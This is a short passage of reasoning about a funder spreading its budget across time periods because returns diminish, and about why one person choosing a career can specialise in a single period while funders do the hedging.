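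The funder spreads the budget because the first projects for each period do the most good. If extra money never became less useful, the whole budget should go to the period where probability times leverage is highest, which is the earliest one in both unequal cases. One person's career is usually too small a part of the total to change that product much, so someone choosing a career can reasonably specialise in one period and leave hedging to funders.
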